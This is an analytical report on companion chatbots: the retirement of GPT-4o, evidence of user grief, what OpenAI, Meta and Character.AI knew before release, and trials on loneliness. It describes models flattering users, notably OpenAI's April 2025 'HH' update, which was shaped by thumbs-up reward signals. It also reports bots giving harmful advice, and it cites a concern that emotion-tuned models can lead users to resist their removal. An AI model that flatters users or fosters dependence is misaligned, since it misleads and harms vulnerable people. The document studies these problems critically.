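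Age checks raise objections about privacy and free speech. A company can't identify children without checking adults too, and it may end up holding adults' identity documents alongside their most private conversations. Altman admits that asking for ID is "a privacy compromise for adults", though he considers it worthwhile. OpenAI mainly uses software to estimate age from the way a person uses ChatGPT. This avoids paperwork but still involves examining people's behaviour, and OpenAI treats doubtful cases as under 18. The free-speech objection is that adults should be able to read and discuss lawful subjects anonymously. A woman may decide not to ask about her violent husband if she has to show a passport first.

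Ambrose instead proposes a "child flag" that parents would set once on a device and that apps with age-restricted content would have to check. Adults would not have to hand over anything. The flag's weakness is that it is optional, so a child whose parents never set it would look like an adult to the apps.

Restrictions on humanlike chatbots can affect many users. In China, national rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and several major providers restricted or withdrew companions that users had created. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, analysed 89 posts and about 3,400 comments and replies on RedNote, a Chinese social network, where users disputed whether the restrictions were proportionate. The rules did not prescribe one way of withdrawing a companion, and other services kept running with adjustments, so some of the burden on users probably came from how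 companies chose to comply.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI took away GPT-4o, a chatbot that many people loved, and replaced it with GPT-5. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

OpenAI gave consumers no transition period. The programmer Willison (2025) recorded at the time, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that when an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI had a sensible motive, since its menu of models confused people and GPT-5 could pick a suitable model automatically.

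Many users were distraught when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. "Now it's just gone, feels like someone died," one wrote. Another, who had thought of GPT-4o as a partner, was scared to talk to GPT-5 "because it feels like cheating". Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) collects these reactions. It also includes a more practical complaint from a subscriber who had used different models for creative ideas, logic, research and writing, and lost that setup overnight.

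OpenAI backed down within a day. On 8 August Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it back. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back, and Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that the $20 monthly fee left many vulnerable people without access. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

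His explanations are hard to reconcile. He posted that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" people's attachment to models "for the past year or so". But Platformer reported after interviewing him that the company had not considered these attachments when it planned the rollout. Perhaps the people who tracked attachment didn't talk to those who planned the launch, but the company had reason to expect some users to grieve.

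The restored GPT-4o did not work quite as before. In September OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, even if the user had picked GPT-4o, and the head of ChatGPT later confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat. OpenAI (2026) then announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the model's popularity, because most users were on the free version and could not choose it.

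Two weeks may not be "plenty of notice" for someone who regards the model as a partner. OpenAI had credited users' feedback with shaping the replacements, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Proof of value or proof of dependence?

Defenders can take the #keep4o protests as proof that GPT-4o was valuable, since people rarely mourn a useless product, while critics see proof of dependence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as a grief reaction driven by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". The paper also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment a safety problem.

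Distress at losing a chatbot is evidence that it was hard to give up, but it doesn't by itself show whether the person was worse off while using it. People can be distressed by losing something good for them, such as a beloved spouse, or something harmful, such as cigarettes.

The protesters had mixed motives. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment and 13% practical reliance, and some expressed both. Wu used a language model to classify eight months of posts and found 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% the model's style and quality, and 29% users' rights (a post could give two reasons). Both samples include only people who cared enough to post under the hashtag, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts,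 so neither study can show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

Replika had already gone through something similar in February 2023, when it removed erotic role-play worldwide after the Italian regulator's order. Companions that had flirted the day before answered "let's change the subject", and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Replika restored the feature for existing users in March. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared posts from before and after the change and found more mourning and signs of worse mental health afterwards. In a separate survey of 101 users recruited from Replika forums, people felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

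The broadest evidence comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which lists 30 occasions when a company changed or withdrew a companion chatbot. For 19 of them, the study analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. It estimated the trend in distressed language over the previous 90 days, adjusted for trends in three unrelated forums, and checked for a jump on the day of the change. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12%, though the range of plausible values for the second figure includes no change. Stress also rose, then slowly eased.

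The jumps were larger when the change removed something the relationship relied on. Loneliness rose more when companies offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or keep the old model for a while. These results are based on language in forums, not diagnoses, and software that counts word patterns might mistake talk of a chatbot's "death" for talk of the writer's own. Do and colleagues also mostly chose events that had already caused complaints, so the average is probably too high for product changes in general.

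Half of the 30 changes were made for safety or regulatory reasons. A company that finds its chatbot harmful may therefore hurt users again when it fixes the problem. Defenders can use this to argue against abrupt restrictions, and critics can use it to argue for more care before release.

### When does a user's choice count?

The argument from user choice is weaker if the product itself creates the wish to keep using it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. A user who enjoys her evenings with a chatbot and is glad that she does has a better claim to be left alone than one who keeps promising himself to stop. A defender can reply that friends, novels and spouses also shape our wishes, and that a friend's charm doesn't make the friendship involuntary. That is true, but friends don't usually adjust their behavior based on what keeps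 millions of people talking, as a chatbot's developer can.

One test of whether influence is manipulative is whether people still accept it once they learn of it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion that used conversational strategies hidden from them. When the researchers revealed the strategies, some participants felt empowered and others felt as if they had seen the puppet's strings. Yun and colleagues concluded that the person and the chatbot shared control of the conversation turn by turn, though the person always decided when to start and stop. This helps defenders of release answer the charge that users are helpless, but a volunteer in a month-long study may find it much easier to stop than someone who has relied on a chatbot for two years.

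Some people who agreed to use a tool become emotionally involved with it without ever deciding to begin a relationship. Defenders can reply that many friendships start by accident, and that users choose again each time they open the app. The second reply is less convincing when leaving is hard. One of Lai's protesters said of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", and Chinese users in the study by Yuan and colleagues found that saved chat records did not always bring back the companion they knew. Defenders who appeal to choice should therefore want companies to make leaving easier, with exports and long notice periods, and to let users end the relationship themselves where possible. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found more closure among people who ended it themselves, although they may have been less attached to begin with.

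By the same standard, OpenAI did not treat adults like adults in August 2025. One protester wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai found rights-based language in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 15% of the others. A company that removes a companion without warning, or switches models mid-conversation, can't claim that it leaves adults to decide. It may still stop selling a product, and no customer can demand that it run an old model forever.

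The argument from choice mostly fails for children, and Altman does not rely on it. He puts safety ahead of freedom and privacy for teenagers. The remaining argument is that some teenagers need the chatbots. When Character.AI phased out open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025, some of them mourned "the only 'person' who listens". Their loss is a reason to help them through the change and find them someone else to talk to, but it doesn't show that they could consent to the risks.

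### When iterative deployment becomes an experiment

Every company learns from its customers, and this is usually harmless, as when a restaurant changes its menu. A release becomes more like a medical experiment when the company suspects a particular serious harm, exposes people who don't know about it, and waits to see how bad it is. Medical researchers have to tell their subjects about the risks, let them withdraw, and decide in advance what would make them stop the trial. Accepting terms of service gives users little of this protection, and few people who signed up for help with emails would have expected to grieve over losing a chatbot.

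Like the charge of recklessness, this description fits later changes to ChatGPT better than it fits the launch. Altman's post implies that OpenAI began tracking attachment around the summer of 2024. If so, it was already tracking attachment when it extended ChatGPT's memory to all past conversations in April 2025. Defenders can rightly answer that a responsible company watches for problems, but the users whose attachment OpenAI was tracking deserved to be told.

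Iterative deployment also relies on being able to correct mistakes. Correcting a flawed companion chatbot can hurt users who have become attached to it, and the longer it is available, the more people the correction will hurt. This is a reason to make the first stage small. A company could try a new memory or voice feature on a few thousand informed volunteers first, and decide beforehand what signs of dependence would delay the wider release.

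## What companies knew before release

Whether a company was reckless depends on what people inside it knew when they decided to release a product. Since 2025, staff interviews, companies' own accounts and lawsuit documents have made this much easier to judge, at least for OpenAI and Meta.

### Hindsight

Anyone who reads these records now knows that some users later came to serious harm, which makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about a quarter of the people asked beforehand whether a city should pay for a flood precaution said that it should. Others received the same information about the risk but also learned that a flood had then happened, and more than half of them called the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

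Lawyers and reporters also look for the warnings that came true. Employees of a large company warn about many risks, and those that never cause harm don't lead to lawsuits. Memos and test results dated before the harm are therefore better evidence than what people remember now.

What a warning was about also matters. Researchers have known since ELIZA that people can grow attached to talking machines, but that is a general risk. A warning that next week's version flatters people too much is far more specific. A company can be reckless without knowing which user will be hurt, just as a driver with bad brakes can be reckless without knowing whom she will hit. But recklessness does require that someone with a say in the decision knew of roughly the kind of harm that followed and knew that it could be serious. A team that has seen testers get sentimental about a chatbot does not therefore know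 that it may feed a user's delusions.

### Warnings before ChatGPT

In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, published a list of 21 risks from language models. One was that people would treat a humanlike chatbot as a person and rely on it too much. The same year, researcher Ajeya Cotra described "sycophant" models, which pursue human approval above everything else. Cotra was thinking mainly of powerful future systems that fool the people who train them, so the warning covered the mechanism of sycophancy but not its effect on lonely users.

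OpenAI's staff had seen such users themselves. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason for some caution, but several executives confirmed parts of the story on the record.

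In 2020 the companion chatbot Replika ran on OpenAI's language model. Many users fell in love with their companions, according to Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, Krueger and others argued that it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

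Krueger now says that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this after the harm occurred, but her tests and the debate took place in 2020, so they were not products of hindsight. At least some people at OpenAI knew two years before ChatGPT's release that vulnerable users would confide in a lifelike chatbot and that the model might give them dangerous answers.

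OpenAI's staff had been worrying about Replika, a companion app with erotic role-play, which makes it harder to defend the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as innocent. But ChatGPT was a text-only assistant that at first talked like "a prudent robot", in the reporters' phrase, so OpenAI's managers could reasonably have expected it to attract fewer lonely people than Replika did. They had much less reason to expect that nobody suicidal would write to it.

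### Google and the founders of Character.AI

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI had one, and mostly kept it from the public. In a January 2022 paper on LaMDA, Google's researchers warned that people might talk to such a program without knowing it was artificial, or attribute a personality to it. Later that year a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and the company dismissed him.

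Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, both listed as authors on the paper, had left Google in late 2021 to found Character.AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly refused to release their chatbot, at least once because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Kentucky's attorney general alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that the two men left because Google considered their technology "too dangerous" to release, Smalley reported for the news site The Record.

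If the allegation is true, the founders knew that a careful company with more staff had looked at similar technology and held it back, which gave them good reason to test thoroughly. The allegation doesn't establish whether Google feared emotional dependence or something else, such as false answers, offensive remarks or embarrassment. Shazeer said in 2023 that large companies saw too much brand risk in launching anything fun.

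Kentucky also quotes Shazeer as saying on a podcast that year that the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". The remark suggests a relaxed attitude to unknown risks, but it does not show that he had been told the product might hurt people, and it is weak evidence of what the company tested.

The evidence of specific knowledge dates from after release. Character.AI's customer support received a complaint in March 2025 about a chatbot that had insulted a user and told them to kill themselves, according to *Character.AI 再遭指控被指输出有害建议* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report on Kentucky's unredacted filing. One complaint among millions of users may not have reached anyone senior, but by then the company had already spent several months facing a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user.

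In October 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general told the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy that the company had marketed its product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They filed the notice to reserve the states' rights in any sale, and a court's acceptance of it would not test the claim. Character.AI usually responds to such charges by saying that its characters are for entertainment and that a disclaimer in every chat tells users to treat what the characters say as fiction. Some form of disclaimer has been there since the early days, but like other such notices, it may do little to limit attachment.

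### The GPT-4o system card

OpenAI released GPT-4o for text in May 2024 and its expressive voice to a wide audience in September. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which OpenAI published on 8 August, describes the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. More than 100 outside testers worked on the voice version between early March and late June. They began with single exchanges, and in the last phase 65 of them held live conversations in the iPhone app. OpenAI asked them to examine risks from anthropomorphism, among others.

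During early testing, OpenAI noticed people using language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." Some told the model "I'll miss you" when testing ended, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI wrote in its system card that the examples appeared benign but needed more investigation to see how the effects might develop over time. It foresaw that some users might need less human company, which could help lonely people but might damage healthy relationships. It also recognized that a model able to remember details about its user could be a compelling product and create "the potential for over-reliance and dependence". It said it intended to study this further.

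OpenAI handled other dangers more strictly than emotional reliance. It graded GPT-4o's risks in cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and its rules forbade deploying a model that scored "high" on any of these until safeguards had lowered the score. To stop the model from imitating people's voices, engineers built software that cut off the output when the voice changed. OpenAI set no score or threshold for emotional reliance, so no test finding about it would have automatically stopped the release.

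Critics can fairly cite the card as evidence that OpenAI had considered emotional dependence before the voice reached most users, but it is much weaker evidence that the company knew the risk was substantial. A tester's wistful goodbye is not a harm, and a few weeks of testing could not reveal the effects of a year of use. OpenAI also published the warning and kept its promise to investigate. That autumn, with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people, but it released the voice widely before it had the results.

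*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a more serious allegation, that Altman overruled his safety team on GPT-4o and cut months of safety testing to one week. The complaint quotes an employee who said, "We basically failed at the process." *The Washington Post* had published that remark in July 2024, in a report on tests for catastrophic dangers. OpenAI replied at the time that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the company rushed its tests for dangers it had defined and graded, it probably took no more care over emotional dependence, which it had not defined or graded. Still, the employee's remark doesn't show that anybody had warned Altman about dependence.

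### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In March 2025, Altman and other leaders at OpenAI began to receive puzzling emails. The writers said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked some colleagues to look into the emails. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the *Times* that they brought this "new behaviour" to the company's attention. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

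A month later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users so much that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

Engineers make such an update with further reinforcement learning, in which they adjust the model until its answers score well. The score combines a number of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI has not published the formula, but a weighted sum is a simple way to picture it:

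R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the score from one signal, and each w is the weight that engineers give to that signal.

For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, even if nobody intended to reward flattery.

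OpenAI thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, together with changes to memory and fresher training data, probably weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company had also seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Engineers narrowed many candidate versions to a handful. They then ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Staff came to call the winning version HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees.

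The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH by hand, in what the company calls a "vibe check". One member told the *Times* that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Accounts differ on how clearly the team warned the company. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off and others worried about its tone. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI concedes that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

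OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the launch process either. The company's safety tests covered questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few experts' contrary impressions, and they relied on the numbers. OpenAI has since described that decision as "the wrong call".

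OpenAI trusted its test results more than it should have. Its A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users preferred, and how much people used the product. People tend to like flattery, so if training on users' approval had made the model sycophantic, these tests were a poor way to detect it. OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour did not depend on users' approval, and their results were generally good too, but none of them measured sycophancy, and both kinds of test missed something the experts had noticed.

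Growth probably mattered too. In early 2023 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced measurements of how often people used it, against some resistance from researchers. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure. A spokesperson for OpenAI said the company watches it because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The rate can be evidence of usefulness, but it also rose for a version the company soon had to withdraw.

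OpenAI released HH, a new version of its model, on 24 and 25 April. Users complained almost at once about its flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model said the idea had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

HH was in general use for only a few days, and it can't have caused earlier harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. He had been using earlier versions of GPT-4o.

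OpenAI's decision to replace the HH update with an earlier version is more damaging to its defence than HH itself. The version it restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's own post described GG as having "more balanced responses", which may be true compared with HH, and acknowledged that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

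From the end of April, OpenAI knew of a specific fault and what kind of harm it might do, but kept a version with that fault as the default for hundreds of millions of people. GPT-5, a less validating model, became the default in August. OpenAI did speed up work on tests for sycophancy, and Altman's use of the word "annoying" suggests that he may not yet have seen the remaining flattery as dangerous. But this comes much closer to recklessness than anything known about the launch of ChatGPT, because OpenAI could have gone back to an older version that was somewhat less skilled at maths and code.

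OpenAI's broader reply is that people were turning to ChatGPT for advice on intimate matters more than they had a year before. Such use may well have grown quickly, but the company had published its own warning about emotional reliance nine months earlier.

OpenAI still felt pressure to grow after this episode, although by then it had reason to know that higher usage was not always a good sign. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

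### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025, Reuters revealed Meta's internal "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules for the staff and contractors who built and trained its chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters story carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

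Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit content that sexualises children. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. According to the document, its examples were not necessarily ideal answers.

Someone probably knew what was in the rules. They allowed a chatbot to describe a child's attractiveness but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and whoever set that age limit must have thought about how chatbots could describe children. Some of those who approved the rules may not have known, because a busy lawyer can miss a bad paragraph in 200 pages.

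Internal Meta messages from early 2024, when the company released its companion chatbots, give a better idea of what senior people knew. New Mexico's attorney general obtained them for a lawsuit, and they became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected in January 2024 to a product that let adults create romantic companions under 18. Meta's head of global safety agreed that staff should push to block this. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that teenagers might mainly use the companions for sexual conversations and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

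The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, overruled such warnings. In a March 2024 message, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that generative AI managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Two employees also discussed work on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. According to a summary of a February meeting, Zuckerberg asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed", citing choice and non-censorship.

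Stone accused the state of cherry-picking, and he has a point about some of the messages. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing, so his views come second-hand. One employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. He therefore seems to have agreed with his safety staff on Sinha's objection. Their serious disagreement was over parental controls and over allowing teenagers romantic conversations that stopped short of explicit sex.

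If the messages are accurate, they come closer than anything in OpenAI's record to the example of the mechanic who warns the driver. Specialists told their superiors about a specific danger to children at around the time of release, and proposed an easy precaution that Meta turned down. Senator Edward Markey had also urged Meta in September 2023 to keep its chatbots away from minors, and his office repeated the request after the internal rules came out. But the staff were warning mainly about sexual conversations, and their messages give much less evidence about whether Meta expected teenagers to become emotionally dependent.

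The best evidence of what companies knew before they released lifelike chatbots is indirect. In August 2026 a judge found that Meta had knowingly designed its social media platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal report showing that Meta knew as early as 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like". It also cites a 2020 presentation in which Meta's researchers described teenagers as driven by emotion, novelty and reward, and therefore "very vulnerable".

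These findings are about feeds and notifications, so Meta could not have learned from them how a teenager would respond to an artificial girlfriend. But it knew, four years before it released one, that teenagers find it unusually hard to stop using a product that rewards them for coming back.

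## What trials show about loneliness and emotional dependence

After testers told GPT-4o that they would miss it, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how a month of regular use affects people. In their trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results.

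The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, an emotionally distant voice, or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to one of three kinds of conversation. The personal group received a daily prompt about their own lives, the non-personal group received a more practical one, and the open-ended group could talk about whatever they liked. The nine combinations had an average of 109 people each, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a parallel paper on the research.

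Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the version or the topic on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use (use that resembles an addiction). Random assignment made the groups alike, on average, in everything else, so if the personal group had ended the month lonelier than the non-personal group, the conversations would have been the likely cause.

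Some accounts of the trial are out of date on this point. For example, 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness".

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising with other people. But Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that both might have changed anyway.

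The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Although the trial was randomised, participants decided for themselves how far to go beyond the five minutes, so this finding is a correlation, and a small one.

### Lonely people choose chatbots

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 200 of whom are lonely. Three in ten of the lonely adults and one in ten of the others use a companion app, and the app has no effect on anybody. Of the 140 users, 60 are lonely, which is 43%. Of the 860 non-users, 140 are lonely, which is 16%. A survey of this town would find that users are more than two and a half times as likely to be lonely as non-users, but only because lonely people were more likely to download the app.

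Even a helpful app could look harmful. If it cured 10 of the 60 lonely users, 50 of the 140 users (36%) would still be lonely, more than double the rate among non-users.

Something similar could have happened during the MIT trial. A woman whose boyfriend leaves her on day nine may feel lonelier, go out less and talk to ChatGPT for an hour a night. Researchers can adjust for how lonely she was on day one, but that doesn't account for the breakup. A team at Aalto University in Finland interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to the chatbots when they were lonely or grieving or when a relationship broke down, according to the university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

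The same timing can also make a chatbot look more helpful than it is. People who download an app at a low point in their lives will often feel better two months later whatever they do, and they may credit the app.

These findings don't rule out harm from heavy use. Loneliness could lead people to chatbots, and chatbots could then make them lonelier. A simple correlation can't separate the two effects.

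### How a month of use changed people's preferences

The clearest randomised effect in the MIT trial is on where people would turn for support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed whether participants would choose an AI for talking about personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. Participants answered both questions at the start and end of the trial, and could say yes to both.

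| Assigned conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% before, 43.2% after | 82.6% before, 72.3% after |
| Open-ended | 24.9% before, 34.4% after | 80.5% before, 75.1% after |
| Non-personal | 20.2% before, 19.0% after | 83.1% before, 81.6% after |

In the personal group, willingness to choose a human fell by 10.3 percentage points, or about an eighth of its starting level, while willingness to choose an AI rose by 11.6 points. The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day for a month, but its members' preferences barely changed. Growing familiarity with ChatGPT, the passing of time and being in a study therefore probably don't explain the shift, because both groups experienced them.

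The open-ended group is the closest to ordinary use, because nobody told its members to discuss their feelings. Software classed only 9.6% of their conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet the open-ended group's interest in taking personal issues to an AI rose almost as much. This fits Shi and colleagues' argument, in their earlier commentary, that people stumble into emotional support while using a chatbot for something else. The evidence that the open-ended group turned away from people is weaker. Their willingness to choose a human fell by 5.4 points, which was not significantly more than in the non-personal group.

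The groups already differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen an AI. Shi and colleagues analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed daily sessions or surveys, and uneven dropout can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. However, they adjusted for people's initial preferences, and the gap grew by the second survey, whereas a gap that arose by chance would tend to shrink. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

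The effect is also on what people said they would do. During the month, the personal group did not see measurably less of other people than the other groups did, and 72% of them said they would still choose a human. Someone who learns that ChatGPT is good for talking through a row with her sister is not dependent on it for that reason alone. Critics can reply that if chatbots do replace human company, preferences would probably change first and habits later.

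Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in two much shorter experiments. They asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them a partner at random, regardless of their answer. After five minutes of texting, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared even among people who had asked for a human. Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be the result of lonely people picking chatbots. But the human was always a stranger, and people might not give up a friend or a therapist so easily.

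### Replika against word games

Unlike the MIT trial, Guingrich and Graziano's trial compared using a chatbot with a different activity. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a measure of belonging and satisfaction with relationships) or how people thought their daily task had affected their relationships.

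The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. The chatbot may have made company more appealing to them, or it may have left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

Among people who answered a survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing, but only 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. This is good evidence against the idea that a companion app hooks almost anyone who tries it. It is weaker evidence about the people critics worry about most, because the participants were paid volunteers who had not gone looking for a companion. Six of the 65 Replika users in the follow-up were still using it when surveyed, and the survey can't show whether any of them was dependent. Continued use is also different from dependence.

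The trial was also small, with 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the other. It had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly half a standard deviation, enough to move an average person past about two-thirds of the group on the loneliness scale. It could easily have missed a smaller effect.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial of 149 people by Chandra and colleagues. One group had daily personal conversations with a general-purpose assistant or similar chatbot, and the other used the internet and AI as usual. Over the five weeks, people in the chatbot group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more.

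### Relief that doesn't last

Defenders of companion apps have good evidence that a chatbot can make a lonely person feel better straight away. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024), talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Users underestimated how much it would help. In a further study lasting a week, people felt less lonely after each daily session.

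However, lead researcher De Freitas acknowledges in a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), that the relief did not build up from one session to the next. Temporary relief can still be worthwhile, as it is with a painkiller, but a measurement taken just after a conversation can't show that a chatbot makes someone's life less lonely.

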